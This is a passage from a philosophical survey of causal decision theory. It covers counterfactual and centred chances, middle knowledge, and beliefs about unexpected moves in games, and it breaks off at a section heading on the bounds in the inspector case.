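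Lewis answered the other objections by denying that tendencies are centred. He imagined a fair coin that someone is about to toss and that will land heads. Because both will happen, it is true that if someone tossed the coin, it would land heads. Lewis had always accepted this kind of centring for counterfactuals. But the coin has only a 50% chance of landing heads in the ordinary sense of "chance", and he wanted tendencies to be chances in that sense. He therefore gave up Sobel's link between tendencies and "would", and kept only weak centring for the imaging function in his decision theory. Rabinowicz's theorem assumes full centring, so it did not apply to Lewis's theory.

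Rabinowicz objected that Lewis's reduction would make it incoherent to accept centring and reject full determinacy, whereas Sobel had allowed that a reasonable person might do both. This is a good objection to the claim that the two theories hardly differ, but a weaker one to Lewis's own theory, which never needed tendencies to be centred.

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow remarks that Lewis's published work gives no clear reason for rejecting centring. The letter gives one, but it is only an appeal to how we ordinarily talk about chance. Rabinowicz replied that decision theory might need a different notion.

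### Chances that depend on later events

Suppose someone bets on a fair coin at generous odds and loses. An act-utilitarian who judges acts by all the facts would say that he acted wrongly, because he lost. If an act's utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their chances, then the chance of losing must have been 1. In his reply to Lewis, Rabinowicz argued that these "practical" chances should be centred, so that the actual outcome of an act has chance 1. He credited the idea to Sobel, who had come round to it by early 1982, though Rabinowicz recalls that Sobel later gave it up.

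Sobel thought centred chances were easy to define. If the agent does A, the centred chance of B given A is 1 if B happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she does not do A, it is the ordinary chance. Rabinowicz thought the second half was wrong. Suppose she declines a bet on heads, but someone tosses the coin anyway and it lands heads. Her bet would not have affected the toss, so she would have won if she had accepted. The centred chance of winning given that she accepts should therefore be 1, not 0.5.

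Gallow shows why this matters for decisions. Someone will toss a fair coin whatever you do, and you can take a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails. You know from a reliable source that the coin will land tails. On Sobel's definition, the bet is worth −$50 if you are going to take it and 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × (−$50) = $25 if you are not. Its expected value is positive as long as your credence that you will take it is below a third, so the theory could recommend a bet you know you would lose. To prevent this, Gallow requires imaging functions to hold fixed whatever the act does not influence, including how the coin lands.

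A centred chance can also lie between 0 and 1 and still differ from the ordinary chance. In one of Rabinowicz's examples, the first of two coins has a 1/2 chance of landing heads and the second a 1/3 chance. A bettor would win if both coins landed the same way, so the ordinary chance of winning is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2. She declines the bet, so no one tosses the second coin, but someone tosses the first and it lands heads. If she had bet, she would have won only if the second coin had also landed heads, so the centred chance of winning is 1/3.

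In 2009 Rabinowicz proposed a definition to cover all these cases, following a suggestion by John Broome. The centred chance of B given A is the limit that the ordinary chance of B given A approaches as time goes on. Suppose you could have bet that a fair coin would land heads three times in a row. The chance of winning, had you bet, starts at 1/8, then rises to 1/4 after one head and to 1/2 after two. If the third toss lands tails, it falls to 0 and stays there, so the centred chance of winning is 0.

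Staffan Angere pointed out a counterexample to the definition, an endless series of tosses in which the coin never lands heads. At every stage, the chance of at least one head in the series is still 1, so the limit is 1. But the centred chance should be 0, because no head ever comes up. Rabinowicz admitted that he did not know how to answer this, but thought the notion clear enough to use without a perfect definition. That seems fair for decisions, since few of them depend on an infinite series of tosses.

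Another consequence, harder to set aside, is that whether an act is right can depend on whether it is done. Suppose a woman can pay 1 for a chance to receive 5 if a fair coin lands heads, and nobody will toss the coin unless she bets. If she bets and loses, the utility of betting is −1. If she doesn't bet, it is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5. So betting is wrong if she bets and loses, but would have been right if she had not bet. Someone who wants to decide by asking which act is right would first have to know what she was going to do. Rabinowicz found this worrying, but took some comfort from the fact that an act's expected utility, which people use to decide, does not depend on what they actually do. It can, however, depend on what they expect to do.

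### The soldier and the armour

Lewis's letter contains a case where this happens. A soldier could spend everything he has on armour, which would greatly improve his chances of surviving tomorrow's battle but leave him a pauper if he did. He then learns, from news of the future that he has excellent reason to trust, that he will survive, but not whether he will be wearing armour. Lewis wrote "I have no idea" about whether the soldier should buy it, because there were excellent reasons both ways. He did not think the temptation to save the money was just the mistake that people make when they take one box in Newcomb's problem. He suggested that the distinction between rational and irrational conduct perhaps presupposes something that is missing here.

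Rabinowicz gave survival a value of 100 and poverty a value of −10. The ordinary chance of survival is 2/3 with armour and 1/3 without. Let c be the soldier's credence, after hearing the news, that he will buy the armour.

| Weights | Value of buying | Value of not buying |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tendencies | 56.7 | 33.3 |
| Credences given each act | 90 | 100 |
| Centred chances | 56.7 + 33.3c | 100 − 66.7c |

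With ordinary tendencies, the news has no effect on either value and he should buy. With conditional credences, he is sure to survive either way, so he should save his money. Evidential decision theory has this second result, and Lewis's formula would too if Lewis had meant it to apply to such cases.

On the centred view, he learns from the news only how his actual choice will turn out. If he is going to buy the armour, he will survive, but without it he would have had only a 1/3 chance. If he isn't going to buy it, he will survive anyway, and buying it would have left him poor and given him a 1/3 chance of death. Averaging over these possibilities, he should buy if c is more than 13/30, or about 0.43. The news raises c, because armour makes survival more likely. If his credence that he would buy was above 13/47, or about 0.28, before the news, it will be above 13/30 afterwards.

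Rabinowicz admitted that it seems very strange for the rationality of an act to depend on how likely the agent thinks he is to do it. But causal decision theory already had this feature, even without news from the future. In an example from Gibbard and Harper, a man believes that Death has predicted which of two cities he will be in and is waiting for him there. The more he expects to go to one, the more reason he has to go to the other. Gallow considers this dependence a defect in the theory, but defends what centring implies about the soldier. If the soldier buys the armour, it probably saves his life. If he doesn't, he keeps his savings and survives. Either way, he does better than he could have expected from the alternative.

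### Tendencies in the inspector case

Centred chances can help with some versions of the inspector case. Suppose the builder keeps her old plan, and the strict inspector then goes home ill before either inspector has opened any of that morning's submissions. The new plan would now have gone to the lenient inspector however it had arrived, so from then on the chance that it would have been rejected, if the builder had submitted it, is 0.3. This makes the centred chance 0.3, although there was no such chance when the builder chose. The illness has the same role as the first coin in Rabinowicz's example, because it would have happened whatever the builder did.

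In the original story, nobody goes home ill. Exactly how the builder's submission would have arrived is unsettled, and if she never submits the plan, nothing later settles it. The ordinary chance of rejection, given that she submits, has no value when she decides and never acquires one, so it has no limit either. In worlds where she does submit, the centred chance is 1 or 0, depending on what the inspector decides. But Sobel's formula requires a tendency in every world to which she gives some credence, and while she is still deciding, these include worlds where she keeps the old plan, so U(submit) is undefined.

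Perhaps we should not derive the tendencies from anything else. Gallow says that Sobel, and later James Joyce, took the imaging function as primitive and allowed that even the chances outcomes would have may be indeterminate. For a world where the builder keeps the old plan, let s be the total weight that the tendency function, given submission, places on worlds where the plan goes to the strict inspector. Here s replaces the credence in the strict inspector that we used in the rota case, so she should submit if s is below 0.4.

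This would solve her problem if she knew what s was. Sobel required tendencies to be positive for all of the closest worlds where the agent does the act, and for no others. Some of these worlds have the strict inspector and some have the lenient one, so s is strictly between 0 and 1. Submitting is therefore worth something between 20 and 70, so she can't tell whether it is better than the 50 she already has. If some further fact gave the plan, say, a 35% tendency to reach the strict inspector, her situation would be like the one with the public lottery, but the original story has no such fact. If we take tendencies as primitive, we can write down a number for s without explaining it, but we are then assuming that s has a definite value.

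Lewis would have objected to any value of s between 0 and 1. One model in Rabinowicz's 1982 paper allowed chances to be "chancy", meaning that a world could have some tendency towards worlds whose tendencies differed from its own. Lewis thought this absurd and proposed a rule to exclude it: if a world v has any tendency towards a world w, given A, then v and w must have the same tendencies, given A. The lottery satisfies this rule, because the chance of rejection at the moment of submission is 0.5 whichever inspector the draw later selects. The original case cannot satisfy it if both inspectors get some weight, because the chance of rejection is 0.8 in some worlds and 0.3 in others, and no single distribution matches both.

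Rabinowicz replied that we should expect such mismatches if tendencies are centred. An untossed coin may have a tendency of 0.5 towards heads, while the tendency is 1 or 0 in the worlds where someone tosses it. A defender of centring can therefore accept a value of s between 0 and 1, but still cannot find out what that value is.

Sobel's theory has one advantage over Lewis's lists of counterfactuals, which gave no value even to the old plan. A tendency function can be defined for one act and undefined for another, so the builder can leave it undefined for submitting the new plan and still use it to evaluate keeping the old one. She then gets the right value for the old plan, 50, but has no value for the new plan to compare it with.

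## What another person would do: free choice and games, 1977 to 2018

So far, each of the builder's two inspectors has had a fixed chance of rejecting her plan. But inspectors are people, and if they choose freely, there may be no fact about what they would decide about a plan that nobody submits, and perhaps no fact about how likely they would be to reject it. Theologians argued about such choices nearly four centuries before philosophers developed causal decision theory. Game theorists face a related question, because a player often has to consider how others would respond to a move that nobody expects.

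### Saul and the city of Keilah

*Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* (Adams 1977) revived a dispute that broke out between the Jesuits and the Dominicans in the 1580s. The Jesuits believed that God governs history and that people often act freely, meaning that neither logic nor prior causes determine what they do. Luis de Molina, a Jesuit, reconciled the two beliefs by holding that God knows what every possible free creature would do in every possible situation, and brings about situations in which people will freely act as he has planned. The Jesuits called this kind of knowledge "middle knowledge".

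The Jesuits' favourite evidence was a story from the First Book of Samuel. David has occupied the city of Keilah and hears that King Saul plans to besiege it. He asks God whether Saul will come and whether the men of the city will hand him over. God answers yes to both, so David leaves, and neither happens. The Jesuits concluded that God knew the truth of conditionals such as "If David stayed in Keilah, Saul would besiege the city."

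Adams doubted both this conditional and the opposite one, that Saul would have stayed away. Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, thought one of the two must be true, which amounts to conditional excluded middle. Adams preferred to say that Saul might or might not have come.

Adams's reason was that he could find nothing to make the conditional true. A prediction can be true because the event it predicts later happens, but Saul never besieged Keilah. David's staying would not have logically guaranteed a siege. It might have caused one, given everything else about the situation, but then Saul would not have acted freely. Saul intended to attack, and his character may have made an attack likely, but free people sometimes change their minds or act out of character. According to Adams, Saul's intentions and character could support only a weaker conditional: "If David stayed in Keilah, Saul would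 *probably* besiege the city."

The weaker conditional did not help the Jesuits, who wanted God to know exactly what would happen, but Adams thought it was "enough for David to act on, if he is prudent". He no longer assumed that outcomes were settled, only that their probabilities were, much as Skyrms and Lewis did for decision theory a few years later.

Suárez had already objected to this move. He thought that "Saul would probably besiege the city" could only mean that "Saul would besiege the city" is probably true. If so, someone who denies that the second could be true cannot consistently assert the first. Adams replied that "probably" describes a tendency the situation would have, rather than applying to the conditional. He meant that a siege would be probable given facts that would definitely obtain if David stayed, whether or not anybody knew them. The weaker conditional therefore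 resembles Lewis's "if she did A, the chances would be such-and-such".

Much depends on the word "definitely". Suppose David could have stayed in Keilah either openly, with his men on the walls, or in hiding with a few companions, and nothing settled which he would have done. Suppose also that Saul would probably have attacked if David had hidden, but not if he had stayed openly. Then no particular facts about David's defences would definitely have obtained, and the weaker conditional has the same problem as the stronger one. The builder is in this position, because Adams's proposal gives her a settled chance for each inspector but not for submitting the plan.

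### Whether closest worlds can help

Alvin Plantinga, who had reinvented the theory of middle knowledge without using the name, defended it with the closest-worlds account of counterfactuals. On this account, "If David had stayed in Keilah, Saul would have besieged it" is true if some world in which David stays and Saul besieges the city is more like the actual world than any in which David stays and Saul does not.

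Adams thought this only restated the problem. If we compare whole histories, the closest world in which David stays may well be one in which Saul doesn't come, for some unusual reason, and the later history of Israel goes much as it actually did. Nobody would conclude from this that Saul would have stayed away. If we instead compare how closely people act in character, the worlds with a siege are closer. But then we would have to say that Saul would definitely have attacked, although we believe he might have acted out of character. Adams concluded that we should reject such a measure of closeness rather than give up that belief.

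He also noticed a difficulty for anyone who uses closest worlds to make decisions. Someone considering an act wants to know what would happen if she did it, and the answer should not depend on whether she does it. But which worlds are closest depends on which world is actual, and that depends partly on her choice. Adams thought the account could survive this. "If I did x, y would happen" is true in a large class of worlds, including some where she does x and some where she does not. She can rely on the conditional if she knows that the actual world belongs to that class whatever she chooses. A strict causal law connecting x with y would ensure this, but no such law governs other people's free decisions.

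### Bribes, butchers and later replies

People are often confident about what others would freely have done. In one of Plantinga's examples, a mayor of Boston has accepted a bribe of $35,000, and it seems clear that he would also have accepted $36,000. Adams agreed, but argued that this is true partly because the mayor actually took a bribe, and a larger offer would not have prevented him from doing so or made it less likely. In Saul's case, there is no actual siege to support a similar claim about what he would have done.

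Adams found another example harder. If he had asked a butcher for a pound of ground beef, the butcher would surely have sold it to him. Adams considered three explanations of this. The butcher would only probably have sold it, and we ignore the tiny chance of a refusal; or his character would have causally determined him to sell it; or his character would have made the sale certain without determining it. Adams thought the third the least plausible, because he could not see what kind of certainty it would involve, but he was not fully satisfied with the other two either. The first is good enough for making decisions, since a customer deciding whether to walk to the shop can treat a 0.9999 chance of a sale as a certainty.

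Adams admitted that he could not refute someone who claimed simply to understand what it is for such conditionals to be true. Suárez had more or less claimed this, holding that each possible person has, for each possible situation, a basic property of being someone who would freely act in a certain way, and that nothing further explains it. Otte (1987), in *A defense of middle knowledge*, replied that Adams had not shown that conditionals about free choices are necessarily false, though Otte granted that he himself had not shown them to be possibly true.

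Some defenders, including Otte, argued that knowledge of what people would do is no worse grounded than knowledge of what they will do. Hunt (1990), in *Middle knowledge*, answered that the two differ significantly. Adams had already pointed out one difference, which is that a true prediction at least has an actual event to match. William Lane Craig argued in *Hasker on Divine Knowledge* (1992) that conditionals about what people would do are grounded in states of affairs that belong to the actual world "logically prior to its full instantiation".

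In *An anti-Molinist argument* (1991), Adams shifted his focus from truth to freedom. He argued that if the facts about what a person would do come before God's decision to create the world, in the order of explanation, then they also come before the person's own existence and choices. A choice is not free, he argued, if such a prior fact rules out the alternative. In *Robert Adams's New Anti-Molinist Argument*, Craig objected to the argument's notion of explanatory priority, which he suspected Adams of using in more than one sense.

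If Suárez or Craig were right, there would be a settled response to every act, however free the responder. If there were also a basic fact of this kind about which inspector the builder's plan would reach, she could have credences about it, and the rule U1 would have the weights it needs. But she would not know what those credences should be, because she would have no evidence about a fact that nothing else explains or makes likely.

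### A move that nobody expects

Game theory makes the question sharper because the person whose response matters is also reasoning. One example is a short version of the centipede game, with at most three moves. In each pair of payoffs, the first number is A's and the second is B's.

| Move | If the player takes | If the player passes |
|---|---|---|
| First: A | (1, 0) and the game ends | B moves |
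| Second: B | (0, 2) and the game ends | A moves again |
| Third: A | (3, 1) and the game ends | (2, 4) and the game ends |

The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts from the end. At the third move A gets 3 by taking and 2 by passing, so she takes. At the second move B can foresee this, so he takes and gets 2 rather than passing and getting 1. At the first move A can foresee that, so she takes and gets 1 rather than passing and getting 0. The game ends at once, although both players would have done better if they had passed at every move.

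If A takes at once, B never moves. But A's reason for taking is that B would take if she passed. B's choice would depend on what he expected A to do at her third move, and he would form that expectation just after A had passed, which, according to the argument, a rational A would not do.

Let p be B's credence, after A passes, that she would pass again at the end. Taking is worth 2 to him. Passing is worth

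4 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 3p

This is more than 2 only if p is greater than 1/3. Now let q be A's credence that B would pass. She intends to take at the end, so passing at the first move is worth

3 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

This is more than the 1 she can take immediately only if q is greater than 1/3. So A's choice depends on what B would do, which depends on how he would explain her surprising move.

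He might think that her hand slipped, in which case she will probably take at the end and he should take now. He might think that she habitually passes, or that she cares about his payoff as well as her own. Then she will probably pass again, so he should pass. Or he might think that she passed because she expected him to pass, and that she plans to take the 3. In that case he should take now.

Suppose that before the game B had a credence of 0.01 that A always passes. Otherwise, he thinks, she takes whenever it pays her to, except that her hand slips with probability e. After she passes, his credence that she always passes should be

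0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × e)

If e is 0.01, this comes to about 0.50, and B should pass. If e is 0.05, it comes to about 0.17, and he should take. Allowing for a second slip at the end raises both figures a little but leaves them on opposite sides of 1/3. In both versions B thinks A is very likely to be rational, and the versions differ only in how likely he thinks she is to slip.

If B was completely certain that A would take at once, his earlier credences do not determine what he should believe after she passes. His credence in each explanation of her passing was zero, so the calculation would require dividing zero by zero, which is undefined.

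### Causes and changes of belief

Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, thought that game theorists could clarify such cases by separating two kinds of reasoning. A player choosing a move has to consider its causal effects. She also has to consider what others believe about those effects, and how their possible actions might affect her own beliefs. The two kinds of reasoning are easy to confuse because both involve questions containing an "if".

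In the three-move game, A's passing would give B a turn, but it would not make A careless or generous. If she is rational and knows it, she can truly say, "If I passed now, I would still take at the end." B can still conclude from her passing that she is the kind of person who will pass again. He would be wrong, but his conclusion might be reasonable. Her statement can be true even if B would draw this conclusion, because it is about the consequences of her move, not about what B would take the move to show.

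A therefore needs both kinds of reasoning. What B would do if she passed is an effect of her act, so a causal decision theorist should consider it. But passing would also change B's mind about her, and to predict how, she has to know how he treats evidence. She cannot assume that he would still believe she is rational just because he does now.

The same distinction matters when players move at the same time. In an endnote to *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, Stalnaker points out that one player's choice may be evidence about another's for a third party, even if it has no influence on it. Robert Aumann had given an example, quoted in Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which two players went to the same business school and a third doesn't know what the school teaches. She may think it quite likely that the two will act alike, without being able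 to guess how. If she learned what one of them had done, she should expect the same of the other, though neither choice affects the other.

Stalnaker supplements a player's credences with a ranking of the possibilities she has ruled out, to describe what she would believe after a surprise. In his simplest illustration there are three worlds, x, y and z. The player is certain of x but ranks y above z, so she would believe y if she learned that x was false. To apply this to B, let x be the world where A takes at once, y the world where she passes by accident, and z the world where she passes from habit. B will respond to a pass by taking if he ranks y above z, and by passing if he ranks z above y. He is equally certain of x in both cases, and the game as actually played would not reveal which ranking he has.

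In *Belief revision in games* (1998), Stalnaker held that the rationality of a choice depends on both players' beliefs and their policies for revising them. But it is hard to justify choosing one policy over another. In *Counterfactuals, Belief Changes, and Equilibrium Refinements* (1993), Bicchieri observed that a pattern of play may be stable under one interpretation of an unexpected move and unstable under another, and that game theorists had no general criterion for judging which interpretation was more plausible. She proposed that players should revise their beliefs so that they lose as little useful information as possible.

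If B has a definite policy, there is a settled fact about what he would believe, and therefore do, if A passed. A may not know the policy, but she can have a credence about it, just as the builder can about an unseen rota. But people do not always have such policies. B may never have considered that A might pass, and trivial details of the moment might decide which explanation occurred to him first. Stalnaker's framework describes players who already have such dispositions. If B has no such disposition, and no chance governs which explanation he would think of, A has neither a settled response nor a settled chance on which to base q.

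Adding that both players are rational and that both know it does not help. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), common knowledge of rationality concerns what players actually do, and does not imply that they would still be rational if they had decided differently. Thorsten Clausing found that backward induction needs this stronger assumption. In *Behavioural versus Habitual Rationality and Backward Induction*, he showed that sufficient knowledge of habitual rationality implies backward induction, while common knowledge of behavioural rationality does not, even when players also know the structure of the game. In the three-move game, B has to regard A's rationality as a habit, and so still expect A to be rational after discovering that A has passed.

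### Skyrms's two models

Brian Skyrms questioned whether the conditionals make sense at all. He observed in *Bayesian subjunctive conditionals for games and decisions* (1998) that decision theorists and game theorists usually handle them so smoothly that nobody mentions them. Philosophers had to discuss them openly because of Newcomb's problem, and game theorists had to because of beliefs about unexpected moves.

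Skyrms (1998), in *Subjunctive conditionals and revealed preference*, approached the problem through the meaning of the payoffs. On a strict "revealed preference" interpretation, a player's utilities only summarize her choices. We write 3 and 2 in the table because A would take at the end, so these numbers cannot explain why she takes. Skyrms then compared two models of games. In the one he called classical, backward induction is valid but does not use subjunctive conditionals, and the relevant conditionals do not make sense. One possible reason is that if the table already records that A chooses rationally wherever she moves, a pass at the first move contradicts the description of the game, and it is pointless to ask how B would explain it.

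In his other model, which he called the limits of reality model, the conditionals do make sense, but backward induction is valid only under special assumptions. The earlier calculation suggests why. If both of B's explanations become less and less probable, then in the limit he is certain that A takes at once. What he should believe if she passes depends on how fast each probability shrinks relative to the other. If he always thinks a habit of passing half as probable as a slip, p approaches 1/3, where he is indifferent. If he thinks them equally probable, p approaches 1/2 and he should pass. If he thinks a habit a tenth as probable as a slip, p approaches 1/11 and he should take. The limit in all three cases is the same ideal game, in which A never passes.

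So the classical model supplies neither a response nor a chance of one, and requires neither. This is little help in a real game, where an opponent might pass and a player who has thought only about the ideal game will not know what to do next. Taking a limit does give a chance, but only if the player can specify which route to the limit to take.

### Closest worlds in games

A few game theorists have built closest worlds into their models. Bonanno reviews their work, mostly as it applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his version, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does. But suppose a player believes that the other would cooperate if she cooperated and defect if she defected.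 She then expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

Many writers consider this belief irrational. Stalnaker, in a passage Bonanno quotes, says that in a game of this form one player's choices "cannot influence the beliefs or the actions of the other players". Bonanno accepts that this is the usual assumption, but thinks that whether a choice is rational depends on what the player believes about her influence. Someone who wants hot water is rational to turn on the tap marked "hot", even if somebody has switched the labels. Similarly, a player may unknowingly face a computer that copies her choice. Cooperating would be best for her, but she may rationally defect if she believes that the other player would defect whatever she does.

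Bonanno also thinks that a belief in matching choices is perhaps far-fetched but need not be irrational, since the choices might have a common cause. Causal decision theorists can agree and still recommend defecting, for the same reason they recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Eduardo Zambrano proposed a closest-world model in 2004. As Bonanno describes it, for each player, each state of the world and each strategy, there is exactly one closest state in which she plays that strategy. The other player does the same thing there as in the original state, so Zambrano assumes a settled response, but the first player's belief about that response can change. Zambrano compares her actual strategy with an alternative using the beliefs she would have if she played the alternative.

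Suppose that Row chooses between Up and Down while Column chooses between Left and Right. Column does better with Left whatever Row does. Row's payoffs are as follows.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 3 | 0 |
| Row plays Down | 2 | 1 |

Row plays Down and is certain, correctly, that Column plays Left. By ordinary standards this is a mistake, because Up would give her 3 instead of 2. But suppose that in the closest state where she plays Up, she is wrongly certain that Column plays Right. Given that belief, she would expect 1 from Down and 0 from Up, so Row is rational to play Down by Zambrano's standard. Column is rational too, and both players may know all this.

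Game theorists call a strategy rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players, who in turn play best responses to some beliefs of their own, and so on. Down is not rationalizable here, because it is a best response only if Row gives enough credence to Right, which no rational Column would play. Zambrano concluded that common knowledge of rationality need not lead to rationalizable play. The usual result holds if a player's beliefs about the other's strategy would stay the same whichever strategy she chose.

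The example may show more about Zambrano's standard than about rationality. Row knows that Column plays Left and that Up would give her more, and she has no evident reason to defer to the mistaken belief she would hold if she played Up. A causal decision theorist judges each act by what the person's actual beliefs imply about its consequences. Oliver Board's 2006 model is closer to this. For each state that a player thinks might be actual, Board finds the single closest state where she plays the alternative, and looks at what the others do there. She is "causally rational" if, by her present beliefs, no alternative would bring her a higher expected payoff. Board proved that this standard agrees with the ordinary one if and only if players believe that the others would not change their strategies in response.

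Bonanno suspects that counterfactuals are not the best tool for this job. A person deliberating says "if I leave at four, I will miss the traffic", and has not yet ruled out any option. Bonanno therefore prefers models that record what a player believes, before she chooses, would follow from each available act. Her choice is rational if it is optimal given those beliefs. Such models don't need a closest-state function, but they take a player's beliefs about other people's responses as given, so they provide no new source for those beliefs when, as in the builder's case, nothing settles the response.

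### Players who can see through each other

In most of these models, the other players keep their strategies when one player changes hers. Halpern and Pass dropped this assumption in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013). Their players are "translucent", meaning that each may believe others would detect a change in her strategy and respond to it.

They begin with two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued carries a large penalty p. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and there is a probability ε that the decision will leak. A firm that learns it will be sued will sue in return. Suppose that r is 1, p is 20 and ε is 0.1. If a firm expects the other not to sue unless it learns of a suit, suing is worth 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1 and cooperating is worth 0. Both firms can rationally cooperate whenever pε is greater than r,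 even though this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A causal decision theorist should be able to accept this, because the leak would be an effect of the decision to sue.

Halpern and Pass represent these beliefs with a function that takes a state, a player and a strategy, and returns the closest state in which she plays that strategy. If she already plays it, the closest state is the one she is in. Her switch might lead others to switch, which might lead to further changes, and the function returns the state reached when these changes have stopped. For each state she thinks might be actual, we find the closest state in which she switches. The probability she gives to a response, if she were to switch, is the sum of her credences in the original states for which the closest state includes that response. The calculation has the same form as Gibbard and Harper's U1.

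The function always returns a single state, not a range of states with probabilities. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that this may seem odd, since their own example involves a probability of a leak. They answer that a state can contain enough information to settle how everyone would respond. In the example, we can distinguish states in which a decision to sue would leak from states in which it would not, and give the first kind a total credence of 0.1. The probability of a leak then reflects the firm's uncertainty about which state is actual.

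Describing the states more richly works well when the responses have known chances. In the lottery version of the inspector case, we could give a credence of 0.4 to the states where the draw would send the builder's plan to the strict inspector, and 0.6 to those where it would send the plan to the lenient one. If we divided the states this way in the original version, we would be adding a fact that the story leaves out, and we would need credences for which the builder has no basis.

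Halpern and Pass also asked which strategies remain reasonable if players may believe anything about one another's responses. They assume that every player is rational, that she believes the others would remain rational even if she changed her strategy, that she believes the others believe the same, and so on. They do not assume that a player would be rational if she switched, since she may have good reasons not to switch.

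These assumptions rule out few strategies. One strategy minimax dominates another if its worst possible payoff is better than the other's best. A strategy dominated in this way is irrational whatever the player believes, because no responses could make it the better choice. Any other strategy might be reasonable, since the player might expect the best response to it and the worst response to every alternative. Halpern and Pass proved that the strategies compatible with their assumptions are exactly those that remain after we delete the dominated strategies, then any that are dominated among the rest, and so on until none is dominated.

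This can still give a definite answer. In one of their examples, two players each announce a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the smaller of the two numbers, and whoever announced the larger one receives an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 brings at most 1, while any other number brings at least 1.5, so nobody should announce 1. Once 1 is eliminated, announcing 2 brings at most 2, while any higher number brings at least 2.5. Repeating this reasoning eliminates every number except k. In the firms' Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, both strategies survive, because cooperating brings at best 0 and suing brings at worst r − p, a heavy loss.

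The test needs only a range of payoffs for each act, so the builder can use it even if rejection has no determinate chance. If we treat submitting as worth between 20 and 70, depending on the inspector, and the old plan is worth 50, neither option dominates the other, and the test permits both. The test would settle her choice if the old plan were worth less than 20 or more than 70.

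## Joyce on chances that nothing settles, 1999

### The extra child

Lewis had put off choosing between his theory and Sobel's until someone gave him a reason to think that counterfactual chances could be indeterminate. James Joyce offered one in 1999, with an example that Gallow quotes. Joyce asked what the chance would be, if you had one more child than you ever actually have, that she would grow up to be a dentist. He answered that no such chance exists, because "the actual facts do not make any chance assignment reasonable".

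The extra child's chance of becoming a dentist differs among the closest worlds where you have another child. In some, she is good at science and her best friend's mother is a dentist. In others, she faints at the sight of blood. No fact about the actual world makes one of these worlds closer than the rest. The proportion of adults who are dentists therefore doesn't settle her chance. It would be a sensible credence that a stranger on a train is a dentist, because the stranger either is one or isn't, and we just don't know which.

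A chance can be indeterminate in this way because there are several ways of doing the act. You might have had the extra child in any of several years, and each would have been a different child. A chance can also be indeterminate because the process that would fix it never starts. Suppose a village has never held a raffle. If it had held one, the first ticket's chance of winning would have depended on how many tickets the villagers bought, and they have never had to decide that.

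Someone who wants to keep Lewis's assumption could reply that these further details have chances of their own. Suppose a clinic would have picked by lot between two embryos, one that would have had a 1% chance of becoming a dentist and one that would have had a 3% chance. Then the extra child's chance would have been 2%. The public lottery in the inspector case and Elstein and Williams's proposal for the prisoner's escape plan work the same way. Elstein and Williams left open whether such an average is the chance that matters to the decision, or only a way to get sensible advice when no single chance does. Either way, there have to be chances to average. Most couples do not draw lots, and if the details depend on people's free decisions, as the raffle does, those details may have no chances.

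Another reply is that a person facing an indeterminate chance should choose a more specific act. If the village committee prints exactly 200 tickets and puts them all in the draw, the first ticket has a 1 in 200 chance. Similarly, if the builder could choose the minute her plan reached the counter, and that minute determined which inspector would get it, she could aim for the lenient one. She would only need to specify enough detail for the chance of rejection to be the same in all the closest worlds.

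This works when the agent controls the details that matter. But the builder controls only whether she submits the plan, and no parent could choose everything that would affect a child's career. Elstein and Williams also point out that people often have to choose between unspecific plans, such as escaping sometime next week, so a decision theory should be able to evaluate such plans.

### Joyce's rule

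When Joyce wrote *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, evidential decision theorists had a good representation theorem, which is a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if she were maximising expected value. Causal decision theorists had nothing as satisfactory. Joyce proved a theorem that serves both theories by treating each as a way of valuing an act on the supposition that the agent does it. Each theory uses one of the two kinds of supposition from the Oswald examples. For Joyce, the causal kind means imagining a situation in which the agent does the act but which otherwise differs as little as possible from the way things are.

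Joyce's causal rule is to choose the act with the highest value of

U3(A) = Σ P_A(W) × V(W)

The sum runs over possible worlds. V(W) is how much the agent values world W. P_A(W), which Joyce calls a causal probability, is how likely the agent thinks W would be if she did A. As in Sobel's theory, these probabilities come from an imaging function, and P_A(W) is the total weight that W receives from all the worlds that might be actual.

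According to Gallow, Joyce thought that these weights should equal the counterfactual chances "when determinacy reigns". If so, U3 gives every act the same value as Lewis's U2, provided that the agent follows the Principal Principle and has no inadmissible evidence. Gallow's proof has two main steps:

1. Supposing an act does not change the agent's credence in any dependency hypothesis K, because whichever K is true would still be true if she did the act. So P_A(K) = P(K).
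2. Within each K, the imaging function weights worlds by the chances they would have if she did A. The Principal Principle requires her conditional credences P(W | A and K) to match those chances, and Lewis's rule uses these credences.

Both rules therefore average the same values with the same weights, and they give the builder the same advice when there is a rota.

When the chance of an outcome C may be indeterminate, Joyce requires only that P_A(C) lie between two bounds. The lower bound is the agent's expectation of the chance that C would have if she did A. To calculate it, we multiply each possible chance x by her credence that C would have that chance, and add up the results. The upper bound is 1 minus the corresponding figure for not-C:

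Σ x × P(A □→ Ch(C) = x) ≤ P_A(C) ≤ 1 − Σ x × P(A □→ Ch(not-C) = x)

If the agent is certain that the chance is settled, the two bounds are equal, and P_A(C) must equal the expected chance. Any credence she has that the chance is unsettled adds nothing to either sum, so it raises the upper bound without changing the lower one. The gap between the bounds equals that credence.

Elstein and Williams mention a similar pair of bounds for theories that use outcomes instead of chances. In these theories, the lower bound on P_A(C) is the agent's credence in A □→ C. This helps explain why U1 went wrong about the $100 ticket. It gave heads and tails only their lower bounds, which were both 0. Joyce's causal probabilities always add up to 1, so U3 ranks acts the same way wherever we put the zero of the utility scale.

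### The bounds in the inspector case

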